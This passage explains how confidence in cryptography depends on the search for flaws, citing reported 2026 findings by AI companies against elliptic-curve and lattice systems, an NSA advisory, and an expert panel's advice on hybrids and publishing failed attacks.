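Confidence therefore depends on how well people and machines have searched for flaws, and even a long search can miss some. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any software, and the companies said they "have always existed". The companies also said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected.

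They did not name the systems. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to the new standards. It listed algorithms to check, and from that list Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections. Cryptographers had believed that the security of these curves in bits was half the key length, but Cook passes on a rumour that a new attack cuts it to a third.

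If the rumour is true, 256-bit keys have 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook estimates that breaking one would cost very roughly $100 million, which a government could afford for an important target. A 384-bit key would still have 128 bits of security, so anyone who followed the NSA's years-old recommendation to use 384-bit curves would still have a long enough key.

Extra key length helps only if the work an attack requires still grows quickly with key size, and a third result from 2026 casts doubt on this for some systems. Anthropic found a quantum attack on the family of mathematical problems behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts, assesses the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes now in use, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum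 operations, which makes it much slower than older attacks. But if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than previously believed.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each system had a 1 in 20 chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The failures may not be independent, though, if the same AI models get better at attacking every kind of system at once.

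The panel also asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. Anthropic has reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream system of this family, and CIRG counts that as part of the evidence for the more conservative designs. Such a report is stronger evidence if the company searched harder. Finding HAWK's flaw took about $100,000, so an unsuccessful search that cost $10,000 would have been poor evidence that HAWK was safe.
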